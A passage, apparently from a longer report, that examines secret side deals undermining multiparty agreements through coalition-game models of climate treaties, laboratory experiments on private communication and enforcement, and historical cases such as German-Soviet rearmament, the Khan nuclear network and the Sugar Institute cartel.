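A rule in the treaty could replace Chander and Tulkens's assumption. Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten countries sign, and ends if any country leaves. Signing is then a strong Nash equilibrium, because no group can do better by refusing. *A Micro Foundation of Core Stability in Positive-Externality Coalition Games* (Rundshagen and Finus, 2006) developed a game of this type, in which a departure breaks up every coalition. Finus notes that its strong Nash equilibria resemble the gamma-core. *A Non-cooperative Foundation of Core-Stability in Positive Externality NTU-Coalition Games* (2003), by the same economists, had found an exact match between the strong Nash equilibria of another membership game and two older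 versions of the core, in which a departing group expects a harsher response.

Such a rule has the same weakness as the threat, because if one country refuses to sign, the other nine would like to delete the rule and continue.

### Countries that look ahead

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis take a middle position, assuming that a country thinking of leaving predicts which others would leave after it. This assumption changes the earlier conclusion about countries that join together.

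A newcomer to the treaty of six could get a payoff of 5 by leaving, but only if the other five stayed. But members of a treaty of five also have a reason to leave, as do members of a treaty of four. If the treaty shrinks to three, the first country to leave gets 3, less than the 3.5 it had in the treaty of six. A country that foresees this will stay, so the expansion from three to six is credible.

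By the same reasoning, a treaty of seven or eight shrinks to six, but a treaty of nine holds because a member that left would end up with 6 instead of 6.5. The full treaty of ten doesn't hold, because any member can leave knowing that the other nine will stay. If outsiders can also join in groups, three of them will enlarge a treaty of six to nine. The ten countries then gain a total of 67.5 out of a possible 75.

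Sareh Vosooghi and colleagues also find much larger treaties than the standard test allows, using a model that combines the economy with the climate. The countries in the model differ from one another and predict the consequences of joining or leaving a treaty, and the treaties they form survive renegotiation.

These results depend on what each country believes the others will do. A country that leaves a treaty of six gets 5 instead of 3 if it is wrong about the other five. Each member of a treaty of five would also prefer others to be the final three, who get only 0.5 each. They might all hurry to leave, or they might stay and keep abating.

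### Calling off the punishment

Countries that deal with one another every year can punish a member for not reducing its pollution. Barrett, in one of his two models, considered punishments that members would have no reason to renegotiate. He found that even with such punishments, a treaty achieves little when many countries are involved.

In the example, suppose a member that fails to abate must make up for it by abating alone for a year while the other members stop. In the treaty of three, the other two each get 1 during that year instead of 0.5, so they would not want to forgive the cheat. If δ is at least 0.75, the cheat would rather accept the punishment than refuse it, and would rather not cheat in the first place. In a treaty of four, each punisher would get 1 instead of 1.5, and in the full treaty, 1 instead of 7.5, so in both cases all the punishers would prefer to forgive.

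A gentler punishment can support the full treaty. Suppose only two countries stop abating for a year, while the cheat and the other seven abate. The two each get 8 instead of 7.5, so they don't want to cancel the punishment. Everyone else gets 5.5. A δ of at least 0.75 is again enough to deter cheating.

But side payments can undo this arrangement. The seven innocent countries lose 2 each from the punishment, while the two punishers gain only 0.5 each. The seven could pay the two to forgive the cheat, and all nine would be better off. If countries expect such a payment, the threat no longer deters cheating. A punishment that benefits the punishers is safe from renegotiation only if nobody else can afford to pay them to drop it.

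Members could instead make it expensive to leave. Grabisch and colleagues let countries join or leave one at a time, with each move visible to the others, and find that a cost of leaving can produce larger stable treaties. They point out that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. In the ten-country example, a country gains 1.5 by leaving any treaty of four or more members if the others stay, so a fee slightly above 1.5 would deter it from leaving. The fee would also make it credible for several non-members to join together. However, it wouldn't persuade a non-member to join alone, and someone would have to collect it from a country that had just left.

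### Breaches and costs that others can't see

Finus points out that membership models assume that a country complies once it has joined. Hidden breaches change the result even for the smallest stable treaty, which has three members. A member that openly leaves gets nothing, because the other two stop abating. If it stays and secretly doesn't abate, the other two continue, and it gets 2 instead of the 0.5 it would get by complying. Two members that cheat together get 1 each, which is also more than 0.5.

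The treaty of three therefore passes the standard test only because departures are public, and the larger treaties depend on the same condition. Countries can't dissolve a treaty, follow a leaver out or make a cheat abate alone if they don't know that anyone has stopped abating. In the example, each country could notice that its own benefit had fallen by 1. Real climate benefits arrive slowly and vary for many other reasons, so they are a poor way to detect cheating.

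A country may also hide how much it would gain from lower emissions. Chander and Tulkens propose transfers that cover each country's abatement costs, with each country contributing in proportion to the damage additional emissions do to it. Abatement by all ten countries costs 25, so if they all report their damage honestly, each contributes 2.5. A country that claims to suffer half as much as the others contributes about 1.3. If it claims no damage, it contributes nothing and ends up with 10 instead of 7.5.

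Chander and Tulkens acknowledge this weakness. In their own model, a country that understates its damage also causes the treaty to cut emissions too little, which harms that country too. In 2006, they knew of no work that dealt with countries misreporting their preferences and countries staying out of treaties at the same time. Yet misreporting can make staying out more profitable. A country that needs a payment of 1.5 to join could claim that its own abatement does it no good, and hold out for 2.5.

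## Laboratory experiments on coalitions and private communication

The models described so far assume that players work out exactly what they and everyone else would gain from a side deal. In a laboratory, economists can pay participants according to such a model, decide who may talk privately to whom, and count how often participants make side deals and keep them.

### A private agreement between two players

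Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, used the three-player game of heads or tails described earlier, with shapes instead of coins. Players called Blue, Red and White each chose a circle or a square. If all three shapes matched, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each and White earned nothing. Otherwise, White earned $15 and the other two earned nothing. Before choosing, they typed messages to one another for 15 minutes. Each player could write to both others at once or privately to either one. They played only once, and nobody knew who else was in the group.

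Blue and Red win or lose together, and they always lose if they choose different shapes. If all three players choose independently at random, Blue and Red win a quarter of the time and expect to earn about $1.88 each. If Blue and Red first agree on a shape, picked at random, they win whenever White chooses the same one, which happens half the time, so each expects to earn $3.75. The agreement has to be private, because if White knew the shape, White would choose the other one and win every time.

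Nash's theory assumes that players who choose at random do so independently, so it cannot represent an agreement to coordinate their random choices. A correlated strategy can, because it assigns a probability to each combination of choices, which lets one player's choice depend on another's. It is a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium if no coalition has a credible departure that makes all its members better off.

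This game has exactly one such equilibrium. Blue and Red both choose circles half the time and both choose squares the other half, while White chooses each shape with equal probability. If Blue or Red switched alone, the pair would be sure to lose. White wins half the time with either shape. Together, Blue and Red can't do better than even odds, because they can't predict White's choice.

The table compares the predictions with the choices of 69 groups.

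| | Blue and Red choose the same shape | Blue and Red win |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition-proof correlated equilibrium | 100% | 50% |
| Nash equilibrium in which everyone chooses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Nash equilibria in which White chooses the opposite shape | 100% | 0% |
| What the groups did | 86% | 45% |

The groups' results were close to the correlated equilibrium and far from every Nash equilibrium. White's choices were not significantly related to Blue's or Red's, so the pairs seem to have kept their secret.

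Ten pairs chose different shapes, which the correlated equilibrium doesn't allow. In four of them, a player had apparently proposed a last-minute change, leaving the partner unsure what to do. In three others, a player didn't choose the agreed shape. One player seems to have misunderstood the game, one pair ran out of time, and only one pair failed to see why they should coordinate.

Moreno and Wooders allowed for mistakes by assuming that each player sometimes picks a shape at random instead of the intended one. With an error rate of about 16%, the correlated equilibrium fits the data well. No combination of the three Nash equilibria fits, even with an error rate of 54%. Players also improved quickly. In extra sessions, people played three times with different partners. Blue and Red failed to match in 2 of 20 first games and 1 of 40 later ones.

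This side deal was easy to keep because neither partner could gain by betraying the other, but it could still fail. In a conversation that Moreno and Wooders print in full, Red suggested telling White that the pair would choose circles, hoping that White would suspect a trick and choose a circle too. Blue made the announcement on the open channel. After several changes of mind, Blue asked whether they were choosing squares, Red insisted on circles, and Blue agreed. Blue then chose a circle and Red chose a square.

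The deal would have been harder to keep if White could bribe one of the partners. Knowing the agreed shape would raise White's expected earnings from $7.50 to $15, while revealing it would lower Blue's by $3.75. A $5 bribe could therefore benefit both, although Blue would have good reason to take the money and lie. Moreno and Wooders kept the players anonymous partly to prevent such promises from being credible.

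### Public and private negotiation

Every group in that experiment had both public and private channels. In *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2016) instead compared groups that could talk only in public with groups that could talk only in private. They divided 120 Columbia University students into committees of three, which repeatedly split 60 tokens worth $3. In each period, a computer picked one member at random to propose a split. The proposal took effect if at least two members voted for it; otherwise, the previous period's split applied again. After each period, the game continued with a probability of 80% (δ = 0.8).

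Some committees couldn't communicate. In the public committees, everyone saw every message. In the private ones, members could write to only one other member at a time, and the third member didn't know about the message.

| Split of the 60 tokens | No talk | Public talk | Private talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets at least 10 | 71% | 95% | 45% |
| Two members share most of the tokens | 27% | 4% | 51% |
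| One member gets at least 50 | 1% | 1% | 5% |

In all three kinds of committee, any two members could vote to leave the third with nothing. They left the third with nothing, or nearly nothing, about twice as often when they could talk privately as when they couldn't talk at all. With public talk, they almost never did this, and 90% of splits gave everyone exactly 20 tokens.

Private talk also made these two-member coalitions last about two periods longer on average. When two members shared most of the tokens, they kept exactly the same split in the next period 58% of the time with private talk, compared with about 17% without any talk.

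Public talk had a similar effect on coalitions of all three members, which lasted about three periods longer. But these figures exclude the first of each student's four games. When Baron and colleagues included it, public talk no longer had a significant effect on how long coalitions lasted. The students may have spent the first game learning to share equally. The effect of private talk on two-member coalitions remains when the first game is included.

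These partners had more reason to betray each other than Blue and Red did. The excluded member could always offer one of them a better deal, as in the earlier example of three people voting on how to split a dollar. The messages suggest that excluded members made such offers. In private committees, proposals for two members to take 30 tokens each were more common when a two-member coalition was forming or breaking up. Baron and colleagues think the proposals made during breakups probably came from the excluded member. Coalition-proofness ignores such offers, but they mattered here, since about four in ten two-member splits didn't survive to the next period.

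In several of the models that Baron and colleagues discuss, coalitions in which two members share nearly everything hold together because each partner fears that accepting a better offer now could mean being left out later. The same models predict an equal split among all three members only if members punish anyone who departs from it or care about one another's earnings. In the laboratory, equal splits were common even though members rarely mentioned punishment or betrayal, and they were more common when members mentioned fairness.

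Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that many students followed a norm of fairness, which is easier to ignore when the victim can't read the messages. They don't claim to have proved this, because the students chose what to write and may have been explaining decisions they had already made. Public talk may also have an effect because a member who sees the others planning a coalition can object or make a counteroffer before the vote.

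The effect should carry over better to pacts between companies if it comes from giving the third party a chance to respond than if it comes from embarrassment. Managers who answer to shareholders might be less affected by embarrassment than students dividing $3.

When committee members couldn't talk, the member making the proposal received about 7 tokens more than the others. Private talk left this advantage roughly unchanged, while public talk reduced it to about 1 token. In committees with private talk, members who received more messages tended to get more tokens. Those who sent more tended to get fewer, perhaps because people write more when they are struggling to find a partner.

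### Deciding whether to join a treaty

Other experiments start with the decision to join an agreement. The standard model of environmental treaties predicts that few countries will join. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this prediction with 500 students in Magdeburg. Groups of ten played ten rounds, always with the same people, and one round picked at random determined their pay. In each round, a player who contributed q points to a joint project earned

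10 × (everyone's total contributions) − q².

A selfish player contributes 5 points, because each point brings that player 10 and the sixth point costs 11. Each player earns 475 if everyone does this and 2,500 if everyone contributes 50 points.

Each student played under one of five rules. Under the first, everyone chose their own contribution. Under the next three, players first decided whether to join a coalition, and only members had obligations. The second rule required each member to contribute the amount that was best for the members as a group, which was 5 points times the number of members, or 20 points each in a coalition of four. The third rule required half as much. Under the fourth, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound all the members. The fifth also used the lowest proposal, but everyone had to take part.

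The table shows the average number of members and how much of the possible gain the groups achieved, counting from 475 as zero.

| Rule | Predicted members | Actual members | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | – | 0% | 21% |
| Members do what is best for the coalition | 3 | 3.5 | 12% | 24% |
| Members do half as much | 6 | 3.2 | 24% | 12% |
| Members are bound by their lowest proposal | Any number | 5.1 | Varies | 29% |
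| Everyone is bound by the lowest proposal | 10 | 10 | 100% | 47% |

Under the second rule, coalitions were about as small as predicted. The third rule, a less demanding treaty, should in theory have attracted enough extra members to double the gain. In the experiment it attracted none, so the group lost half the gain.

The fourth rule attracted more members, although they sometimes had obligations nearly as heavy as under the second. On average, they contributed 83% of what was best for the coalition. One difference is that they could see how many others had joined before committing to an amount. If few had joined, they could propose a low minimum, so joining was less risky.

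However, a single reluctant member could hold down everyone's obligation, and members contributed exactly the minimum about two thirds of the time. Larger coalitions also required a smaller share of the contribution that would have been best for them. When the minimum was demanding in one round, players were less likely to join in the next.

Dannenberg and colleagues ran only ten rounds, and the results were still changing when the experiment ended. With no coalition, average contributions fell from 15.7 points in the first five rounds to 8.9 in the last five. When the lowest proposal bound everyone, average contributions rose from 16.8 to 27.5, as some groups learned to propose high minimums. A longer experiment might have found a larger difference in contributions, so the averages probably understate what an agreement among everyone can achieve.

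### Members who can cheat

McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, let members break their obligations, whereas software enforced them in Dannenberg's experiment. Students in groups of ten decided whether to join an agreement to produce one unit each of an unnamed product. Every player started with 8 experimental dollars and gained 3 for each unit that anyone produced, while producing a unit cost 7. A player who produced alone would lose 4, but three who produced together would each gain 2.

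In the simplest version, members couldn't cheat, and the agreement took effect if at least three players joined. In a second version, members could join and then secretly fail to produce. To deter this, each member paid 8.08 towards inspections. An inspector checked each member with 80% probability and fined those caught cheating 6. Because of the extra cost, the agreement could benefit its members only if at least six joined. In a third version, nobody could cheat, but producing cost as much as production and inspection together in the second, and the agreement again needed six members.

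In theory, the second version should do better than the first. The expected fine is 4.8 and cheating saves only 4, so nobody should cheat, and the agreement needs twice as many members to be worthwhile. McEvoy and colleagues found that the second version did worse.

| Version | Members needed | How often an agreement formed | Average members when it did | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
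| Low cost, no cheating possible | 3 | 96% | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Cheating possible, members pay for inspections | 6 | 54% | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| High cost, no cheating possible | 6 | 62% | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The comparison between the last two versions isolates the effect of cheating. Agreements formed about equally often in both, but nearly a third of members cheated when they could. Members who complied earned an average of 7.67, slightly less than the 8 they would have earned without an agreement.

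It isn't clear how much to conclude from the cheating. Complying paid an average of only 0.8 experimental dollars (eight US cents) more than cheating, so some students may have thought the gamble worth taking. With millions at stake, a company would calculate more carefully, but it would also put more effort into evading the inspector.

Students cheated individually. They couldn't communicate, members chose at the same time whether to comply, and inspection results stayed private. Students also met different people each round, so they couldn't build trust or punish a cheat later. A member who cheated had no reason to want others to cheat too, since each additional cheat reduced everyone's payoff by 3. A pact in which one breach makes another more profitable might do even worse.

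McEvoy and colleagues then changed the second version so that the agreement took effect only if all ten players joined. Members cheated about as often as before, but agreements formed much more often and the groups produced significantly more. Because every player was needed, nobody could hope to stay out and benefit from the others' work. The students could also see how many others had already joined when they made their decisions.

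In the earlier example of ten countries, such a rule was weak because nine of them would want to continue without the tenth, but nine students couldn't do this because the experimenters had fixed the rule.

### Paying others to hold back

*Governing climate geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether payments between countries could prevent one country from cooling the planet too much. Solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It could be cheap enough for one country to do alone. Countries disagree about the best temperature, so the one that wants the most cooling could impose its choice on the rest.

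The experiment involved 264 students at the University of Bologna. They played in teams of two, partly to imitate how countries have to reach collective decisions. In each period, a team started with 150 tokens and paid 4 for each unit of cooling it provided. It lost another 10 for each unit by which total cooling differed from the team's ideal, which was 2, 6 or 10 units.

Suppose a team that wants 10 units faces one that wants 2. Without payments, the first team provides all 10 units and ends with 110 tokens, while the second ends with 70. If the first provided only 2 units, it would end with 62 tokens, a loss of 48, and the second would end with 150, a gain of 80. Both teams would therefore benefit if the second paid the first between 48 and 80 tokens to do so.

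Ghidoni and colleagues compared two payment schemes. In the first, any team could promise any other up to 150 tokens for keeping its cooling within a chosen limit. In the second, which imitated a treaty, teams could promise only 34 or 70 tokens and request a total of only 2 or 6 units, and the teams that wanted the most cooling could receive payments but not make them. In both, everyone saw the promises, and the software paid automatically if the recipient complied.

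Payments improved the results only modestly, though the treaty did somewhat better than the free exchange of promises. Under the treaty rules, payments occurred 48% of the time between two teams and 28% of the time in groups of six. Many promises weren't in the interest of both sides, and some recipients refused offers that would have benefited them. Ghidoni and colleagues conclude that neither confusion nor low stakes was a major reason for the failures.

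The payoffs may explain why groups of six had more trouble. Each group had two teams of each type, and the best total was 6 units instead of 10. Reducing the total by 4 units would cost the two teams that wanted 10 a combined 64 tokens and gain each of the other four 40 tokens. Under the treaty rules, two promises of 34 tokens each would be enough to secure the reduction. A team that made one of these promises would keep only 6 tokens of its gain, while a team that made none would keep all 40, so each of the four would prefer that two others make them.

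These payments failed under conditions much more favourable than those of a secret side deal. Nobody had to trust a promise, whereas developer B in the earlier example couldn't rely on A to pay after the breach. Everyone also knew everyone else's gains and losses. These failures suggest, but don't establish, that partners in a secret breach would find it even harder to agree on a price.

But Bologna's teams couldn't talk to other teams, and could bargain only by making promises at the start of each period. Conversation might have prevented many of the unsuitable offers. It helped players coordinate in both experiments that allowed it, and people planning a side deal can normally talk.

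### From students to governments and companies

In most of these experiments, software or an inspector did part of an outside enforcer's job by imposing the majority's split on the Columbia committees, holding members to their contributions in Magdeburg, and guaranteeing payments in Bologna. Only Blue and Red had a side deal that depended entirely on their word, and their interests were identical. No secret partners in these experiments had a joint project that each could seize from the other, as two AI developers could seize the model they built together.

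Governments and companies also differ from the students in ways that could make side deals either more or less common. They have lawyers and experienced negotiators, and experience mattered in the laboratory, where Blue and Red made far fewer mistakes after playing once. They usually know one another and expect to meet again, whereas Moreno and Wooders kept players anonymous and McEvoy and colleagues reshuffled the groups every round. A long relationship helps partners trust each other with a side deal, but it also gives them more to lose if the rest of the group finds out. A secret deal between large organisations also involves many people, any of whom might reveal it.

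None of the five experiments let players make secret payments to one another, so they don't test Ali and Liu's theorem that partners who can pay each other secretly must together get at least what they could secure by acting as one player. Baron and colleagues varied how secret messages were, but members couldn't transfer tokens outside the vote. Ghidoni and colleagues allowed transfers but showed every promise to the whole group.

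A direct test could build on the Columbia committees by letting members give one another tokens outside the vote, openly in some committees and secretly in others. An equal split gives any two members 40 tokens between them, although together they could vote themselves all 60. The third member could respond to a bribe if payments were public. Ali and Liu's reasoning suggests that secret payments would make equal splits much harder to sustain, perhaps even in committees that discussed everything else in public.

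## Secret deals in past treaties and cartels

Governments and companies have made the kind of secret deal that the experiments left out. The German army built weapons in the Soviet Union that a peace treaty had forbidden, Libya and Iran bought nuclear equipment from a Pakistani engineer's smuggling network, and American sugar refiners gave customers discounts that they hid from one another.

### German weapons on Soviet soil

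The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned the country from producing aircraft, heavy artillery, armoured vehicles, submarines or chemical weapons. Allied inspectors oversaw the disarmament. Germany had lost the war and had little choice about signing. But no court or police force could enforce the treaty, and in practice it depended on whether Britain and France would act. Soviet Russia, then fighting a civil war, wasn't a party.

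Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* describes what Germany and the Soviets, both outcasts, wanted from each other. The German military, the Reichswehr, wanted a place to make and test weapons out of inspectors' reach. The Soviets wanted capital and engineers to rebuild an arms industry that the civil war had devastated. Both also hoped to see Poland destroyed.

Germany and Soviet Russia opened talks in 1920. By 1922 the Reichswehr was investing its own money in an aircraft works outside Moscow and a chemical weapons complex near Samara. In April 1922 the two countries openly restored relations in the Treaty of Rapallo. Their armies then worked out a framework for military cooperation at what War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* calls a series of secret summits.

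Three bases followed. The Germans leased Lipetsk in 1925 and used it to train pilots and test prototypes from six of Germany's seven remaining aircraft makers. In return, the Soviet air force could examine everything the Germans brought there and train its own men alongside them. At Tomka the two sides experimented with spraying poison gas from aircraft. At Kama more than 200 German and Soviet students learned to drive, command and maintain tanks. Soviet engineers copied a tank suspension by the German manufacturer Krupp, and the Germans borrowed the design of a three-man turret.

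This arrangement avoided the problem that made developer A's payment to developer B fail. Neither side had to deliver everything first and trust the other to reciprocate later, because the Soviets received machines and know-how in return while the Germans were using the bases. The prospect of another season of training also gave both sides a reason not to cheat in the current one.

Both sides worked hard to hide their cooperation. German chemists travelled to Russia as employees of a "Society for Agricultural Products". The Reichswehr concealed much of the work from its own government and feared that the Allies would use it as an excuse to occupy Germany. The Soviets didn't want foreign communists to learn that they were working with aristocratic officers who had recently put down revolutions.

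On December 3, 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* reported secret arms shipments from Russia to the Reichswehr. The scandal brought down the German government, but Britain and France did nothing. The inspectors left Germany the following month, at Britain's request, after reporting that Germany had never fully disarmed. After a pause and more revelations in 1928, Russia and the Reichswehr expanded the programme with the approval of Stalin and the German foreign minister. It peaked in 1931. Most of the bases closed after the 1933 season, once Hitler felt confident enough to train and test in Germany.

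According to Johnson, by 1927 the British saw Germany as a potential partner, while the French saw it as a future enemy. Britain would therefore have lost a potential partner by punishing Germany, and France had no firm alliance with Britain to rely on if it acted alone. This is a historical example of punishers preferring to forgive, as in the models of environmental treaties.

By 1932 Germany had dozens of aircraft prototypes, trained officers and a plan to expand quickly to 21 divisions. Soviet tank production had risen from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, partly with German help. Johnson thinks the secret work was a large part of why Germany was ahead in the arms race by 1936, when its troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland and France did not respond with force. Other historians think the bases had much less military value, and their effect is hard to separate from that of Hitler's far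 larger rearmament at home.

The two governments became partners again in August 1939 and divided Poland between them. In June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

### Centrifuges for Libya and Iran

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. Libya and Iran joined the treaty, but Pakistan never did. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's weapons programme, sold Libya and Iran technology for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that a bomb needs.

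A member that wants a bomb may take decades to develop centrifuges alone. Khan had designs and suppliers but too few customers, so each side had something the other couldn't easily find elsewhere. The buyers paid for parts, complete machines and drawings. Both sides hid the payments, shipments and workshops.

Khan first offered Libya centrifuges in 1984, but the Libyans declined because they lacked the people and the money, according to an IAEA inquiry reported by the Los Angeles Times (2008). The newspaper reported that Libya contacted the network again five years later, whereas Dawn's *Network used net to diffuse knowhow* dates the next contact to 1995. Deliveries of centrifuges and components began in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association, and Libya eventually ordered 10,000 machines. When the order became public, the arms control expert Jon Wolfsthal told the Los Angeles Times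 (2004) that he was surprised by its size and by how long Libya had kept its programme secret.

The deal ended after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. In December Libya gave up the programme and promised to explain how it had obtained the equipment, and the United States later lifted its heavy sanctions. Malaysian authorities arrested Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, one of Khan's main associates. Business Recorder reported that his testimony led the police to name other suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

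Libya got little for its money. IAEA (2008) records that Libya told the agency it had never enriched any uranium, and another expert told the Los Angeles Times that the Libyans couldn't even get the centrifuges working. A buyer in this position can't sue the seller or complain to other customers.

After the deal collapsed, the former partners gave evidence against each other. Libya at first confessed only to a programme dating from 1995. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, members of the network then gave the agency information that didn't fit this account, and in 2007 and 2008 Libya supplied a new one that began about a decade earlier.

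Iran first made contact with Khan's network at about the same time as Libya, but got much more from it. It copied Khan's centrifuge and learned to make its own. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Iran was enriching uranium there by 2006. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) covers Iran's response to three Security Council resolutions that imposed sanctions. In the same month, World Nuclear News' *IAEA* (2008) reported that the agency had finished its investigation in Libya and reached deadlock in Iran.

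In the repeated games described earlier, a breach brings only a temporary gain, but Iran's gain was permanent. By the time the sanctions came, Iran no longer needed Khan, and no punishment could take away what its engineers had learned.

### Discounts on sugar

At the end of 1927, American cane sugar refiners founded the Sugar Institute, a trade association that operated as a cartel. A federal court ruled against the Institute in 1934, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1936.

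Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied detailed notes of the Sugar Institute's weekly meetings. The Institute didn't fix prices or output. Its most important rule was "open pricing", which barred refiners from giving secret discounts. A refiner could still cut its price if it announced the cut.

To see why this raised prices, suppose a refiner sells 1,000 tons a month at a profit of 10 a ton. By offering a discount of 2 a ton, it could win a new customer who would buy another 100 tons. If the discount stays secret, the refiner earns an extra 800. If it has to announce the lower price and charge it to everyone, it loses 2,000 on its existing sales, and the new customer has no reason to switch because the other refiners will match the cut.

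The side deal here was between a cartel member and a customer outside the cartel. The sale itself was visible to anyone and did not breach the agreement, but the concession was secret and could take many forms besides a lower price. A refiner might charge the announced price and then overpay the customer for storage, or overlook a late payment. The Institute therefore standardised contract terms as well, so that a hidden discount would show up as an unusual contract.

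A refiner wanted nobody else to know about a discount, but the customer might show the offer to other refiners to try to get a better one. A customer known for talking would probably receive fewer offers, though. In Stigler's theory, firms had to infer a discount from lost sales, while the Institute's members could also pick up rumours from the trade and ask about them at the next meeting.

The refiners used these meetings to decide whether a member had cheated and to explain in advance anything that might look like cheating, such as a cheap sale of damaged stock. These discussions let them avoid some of the false alarms that set off price wars in Green and Porter's model.

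But the Institute couldn't inspect its members' books as easily as a company can inspect those of its own divisions. Genesove and Mullin point out in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that even a company's head office may struggle to get bad news from a division whose managers' pay depends on performance. A trade association has the same difficulty and less authority over its members.

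Refiners did cheat, and the others retaliated only mildly. Both facts fit poorly with standard theories of cartels, in which the threat of severe punishment keeps members from cheating at all. The refiners may have tolerated a few discounts because a price war would have cost all of them more. If so, the cartel survived and kept prices up by limiting cheating, even though the equilibrium concepts require that there be none.

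### Secret alliances in the data

Political scientists have counted secret agreements between states, but these are mostly military alliances rather than deals to break a treaty. Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, found that more than 80% of the ties between allies were partly or wholly secret between 1870 and 1916. Secret pacts were rare in other periods.

Kuo explains the cluster by how secret allies interpret public alliances. If a state keeps one alliance secret but announces another, the secret ally will conclude that the other relationship matters more. A state with an important secret ally therefore has reason to keep its other alliances secret too, and secrecy can spread from one alliance to the next.

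Bils and Smith (2025), in *The logic of secret alliances*, examine why states hide alliances, even though an alliance can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. In their formal model, an alliance adds to its members' strength but may also reveal whose side they are on. If states are very unsure about one another's loyalties, a public alliance may show that a supposed friend is really an adversary, so the allies do better to hide it. The model also implies that secret alliances weaken the deterrent effect of public ones.

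Secret alliances had nearly disappeared by the Cold War. Bils and Smith attribute this to the division of the world into two blocs, which made loyalties clearer, and to nuclear weapons, which made public alliances better at deterring attack. This is plausible for the years after 1945, but it doesn't explain Kuo's finding that secret pacts were also rare before 1870 and between the world wars, when there were several great powers and no nuclear weapons. Kuo's account is a better explanation of a sudden cluster, though it also needs a reason why the first important alliance was secret. Both explanations are hard to test because the data contain only one large cluster.

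The German-Soviet partnership fits Bils and Smith's reasoning fairly well. The public Treaty of Rapallo showed that the two countries had diplomatic relations, while the secret bases, if discovered, would have shown that Germany was preparing for war against the powers it was negotiating with. As long as Britain didn't regard Germany as an enemy, Germany had good reason to keep the bases secret.

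Researchers have also linked secret alliances to war. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises work by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who argue that a hidden ally can make both sides too confident. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 5. One has a secret ally and knows it has a 70% chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 65. The other thinks the odds are even and won't give up more than 55. They fight, although they would have compromised if both had known about the ally. But states that expect a war also have more reason to look for secret allies, so the link doesn't show that secrecy causes war.

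Millard suggests in *Secret Alliances* that two states form a secret alliance when bargaining with a third breaks down, and that they may later renege because of new leaders, a change in the threats they face or conflicting promises to others. Italy's secret agreement of 1915 illustrates both the forming and the reneging. Italy was formally allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary when it agreed with Britain, France and Russia to change sides in exchange for territory. After the war, its new partners didn't hand over all they had promised. Italy had already done its part, and by 1919 the others no longer needed it.

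### Exposure and punishment

In each of these cases, other parties noticed the breach sooner or later, but their responses varied widely.

| Deal | What was secret | How others found out | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Soviet Union | Bases, weapons and training | Newspaper report, 1926 | Britain and France did nothing |
| Libya and the Khan network | Purchases and equipment | Intercepted shipment and Libya's confession, 2003 | Removed the equipment and lifted sanctions |
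| Iran and the Khan network | Purchases and an enrichment plant | Exile group's announcement, 2002 | Imposed sanctions from 2006 |
| Sugar refiners and customers | Discounts, but not sales | Discussion at weekly meetings | Retaliated mildly |

Libya was treated better after it confessed than before, which may encourage other violators to confess but does little to deter a first breach. Pakistan's government, which had no obligations under the treaty, pardoned the man who had sold the equipment. The developers' pact in the earlier examples has the same gap, because its members can stop cooperating with one another but have no similar leverage over data-centre company D.

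Distrust between secret partners protected the pacts they were breaking less than one-off games would suggest. Germany and the Soviet Union kept their bargain for over a decade, and the Soviets offered to renew it several times between 1934 and 1938. The two countries dealt with each other every year, wanted different things and would both have suffered from exposure. Khan's network had a weaker hold on its customers. Once Libya could gain more by confessing than by buying, the deal gave it no reason to stay silent.

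The sugar refiners' deals come closest to the secret payments in Ali and Liu's theorem, because the refiners hid the concession itself. The Institute responded by trying to make payments public, with some success, because refiners sold a uniform product under contracts they could standardise. The German army and the Soviets exchanged training, designs and access to land, which have no standard contract and often no invoice.

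### Deals that left no record

We know about all these deals because somebody exposed them, confessed or left papers behind. The record is missing deals that stayed secret and deals that nobody attempted because the pact deterred them.

The number of exposed deals alone cannot show how often treaties deter secret breaches or how often breaches stay hidden. Suppose governments consider 100 secret breaches. Fear of discovery stops 60 of them, 30 go ahead and stay secret, and 10 come to light. The treaties have deterred most breaches, and three quarters of the attempts have stayed hidden, but historians would find only the ten exposed deals. They would find the same ten if governments had considered only ten breaches, tried them all and failed to hide any, although the treaties would then have deterred none.

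Evidence from exposed cases omits the secret deals that held, so partners in secret deals look more careless and disloyal than they are. It also omits cases where nobody attempted a breach, which makes pacts look weaker than they are. These omissions bias the evidence in opposite directions, and adding more exposed cases wouldn't correct either error.

The Bolsheviks published the Tsar's secret treaties in 1917, and other governments opened their files after the First World War, which is partly why scholars know so much about the alliances of 1870 to 1916. Some of the contrast with the period since 1945 may come from files that are still closed. Closed files can't explain why Kuo finds so few hidden pacts before 1870, since the archives from those years have been open for a long time.

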